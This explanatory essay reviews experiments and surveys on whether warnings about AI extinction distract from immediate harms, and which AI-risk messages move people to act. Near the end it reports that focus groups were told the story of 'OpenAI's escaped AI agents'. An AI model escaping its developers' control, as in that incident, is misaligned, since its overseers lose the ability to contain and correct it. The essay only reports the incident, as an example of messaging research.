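The journal *Nature* put the objection most bluntly in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who replied to it at length, reports in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Like other critics, *Nature* also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine serves technology firms.

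Price replies that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and a danger to the whole species should have to be rarer still. The journal could therefore dismiss extinction only if it was almost certain the risk was negligible, and Price thinks it lacked the expertise to be that certain. He adds that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk anyway.

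This is a good argument for taking extinction seriously, but it doesn't show whether warnings about it displace other concerns. Price accepts that time and money are limited. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), claimed that talk of extinction distracts both "the public and regulators". The main experiments so far have tested only the claim about the public.

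### Three experiments on crowding out

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three experiments. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. All were members of Prolific, like the Observatory's participants.

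Each experiment divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

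Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. Across the studies they made three kinds of rating:

- capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore also calculated stricter results that adjust for the number of tests, which the last column uses.

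| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Passes the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
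| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. This is better evidence than the Observatory's tests that warnings change minds, because it compares people who read the headlines with people who read none. The effect was modest, at 6% or 7% of the length of the five-point scale and about 3% of the ten-point scale, where it could be due to chance.

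There is fairly strong evidence that extinction warnings don't crowd out concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for these harms are rises, including the only one that clearly passes the stricter test. If anything, reading that AI might end humanity made people slightly more inclined to believe that it could also cause immediate harms.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which only just failed the stricter test. Because critics would have predicted this result, it deserves more weight than an isolated negative result usually would. Study 3, which had a larger sample, did not reproduce it. The published significance level implies that the true effect in Study 3 could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That range includes a small loss of concern but not one as large as in Study 2, at least among the Americans in Study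 3. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, which may explain the difference.

In Study 3, participants rated catastrophic risks and immediate harms about equally for impact, and rated immediate harms higher for capability and likelihood. The impact ratings are also evidence against the idea that people list job loss first only because it seems likelier than losing control of AI, which they consider far worse. If that were true, they should have rated catastrophic risks much higher for impact. The evidence isn't decisive, because "significant" is a vague word and someone who gives mass unemployment a nine out of ten can go only one point higher for human extinction.

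The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarised the study as "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". This overstates the findings, because job loss was one of several immediate harms in the study and the main results combine them. The study therefore can't show that people worried more about jobs in particular than about survival, or that concern about jobs held steady while concern about another harm, such as misinformation, rose.

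Another survey suggests why crowding out may be rare. Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 worries, including job loss, superintelligence and people handing more and more control to AI. Job loss ranked fourth on average, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Every pair of worries was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match), so people who worried more about one danger mostly worried more about the others. The survey compares different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person hears a new warning, and some participants may give high ratings to everything. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide among dangers.

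### What the experiments leave untested

The experiments used five headlines, which take a couple of minutes to read, while the coverage of 2023 went on for months. The experiments also showed some people extra headlines about extinction without removing any other news, but in a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction leaves less room for one about biased hiring software. Readers might then care less about biased hiring because they never heard of it, even if the extinction story had no direct effect on their views.

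The same is true of other institutions with limited time or money. A Senate subcommittee that devotes its one AI hearing of the month to superintelligence can't use it to discuss wages, and a foundation that funds work on extinction has less left for work on jobs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji worried about this kind of distraction in Congress in 2023, but surveys of the public can't show whether they were right. To find out, researchers would have to count hearings, bills, grants and news coverage before and after the warnings, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Existential risks received a low share of news coverage, which suggests that they didn't overwhelm newsrooms but doesn't show which stories editors dropped.

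Attention to one danger can also help with another. A hearing about extinction, for example, could lead to testing rules that also catch biased software. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued in 2023 against treating extinction as an urgent priority. In response to Hoes and Gilardi's article, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the fear about policy had come true either. He wrote that since President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one well-placed observer's judgement, and it carries extra weight because it goes against his earlier position.

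### Which messages move people to act

Warnings can raise concern about extinction without leading anyone to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition, contact their representative or take other action.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. Like a list question, this method forces people to choose.

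Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk came last. They ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth of six.

The people who ran the test had an interest in AI campaigning, but not in getting this result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press for stronger AI policy, and they recommend the kind of campaign that organisations like theirs could run, but that gives them little reason to favour one theme over another. They take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would presumably have been pleased to find that such warnings worked on everyone else.

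The design has more serious limits. The scores are relative, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages were stirring. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change its average a lot. The average for mental health was well below the middle because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the average would have been about zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with three better-written messages.

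Above all, the test recorded only what people said would move them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) also measured action, in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a fictitious political statement warning that AI and automation would worsen working conditions and reduce the number of jobs. Reading it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, from a base of 64%. All participants were also offered a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, and about 3% did. If only about one in 14 people who intend to sign a petition about AI and the economy do so, the success of the jobs messages in the 2025 test may not lead to much action either. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups suggest the same, since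 people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Remembering a danger is only the first step towards acting on it. Most people could name an asteroid strike as a possible cause of extinction, but very few write to their representatives about asteroids. To act, people usually also have to believe that the danger is likely, that it will affect them or their family fairly soon, and that a particular law or petition would help. The extinction statement was very good at making people remember the danger, but a single sentence could do little to convince them of these other points.

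Search data fit this account. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in late May 2023, though from a very low base, and hardly responded to the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when press reports of a concrete harm, the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, prompted people to look it up.

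Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research on other subjects. The point about death is hard to reconcile with the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which helped to move opinion on nuclear weapons while showing the destruction of an American city. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, since nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and millions of people remembered the bombing of others.

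If that is right, extinction warnings about AI should become more persuasive after something alarming has happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an example. In focus groups in July 2026, the research firm argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's escaped AI agents. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

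In July, participants had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident made the danger more believable but wasn't needed to win support for regulation. Engagious was looking for effective messages and did not report the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, such as by openly admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. A stronger test would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the story of the incident, then count how many in each group signed something.
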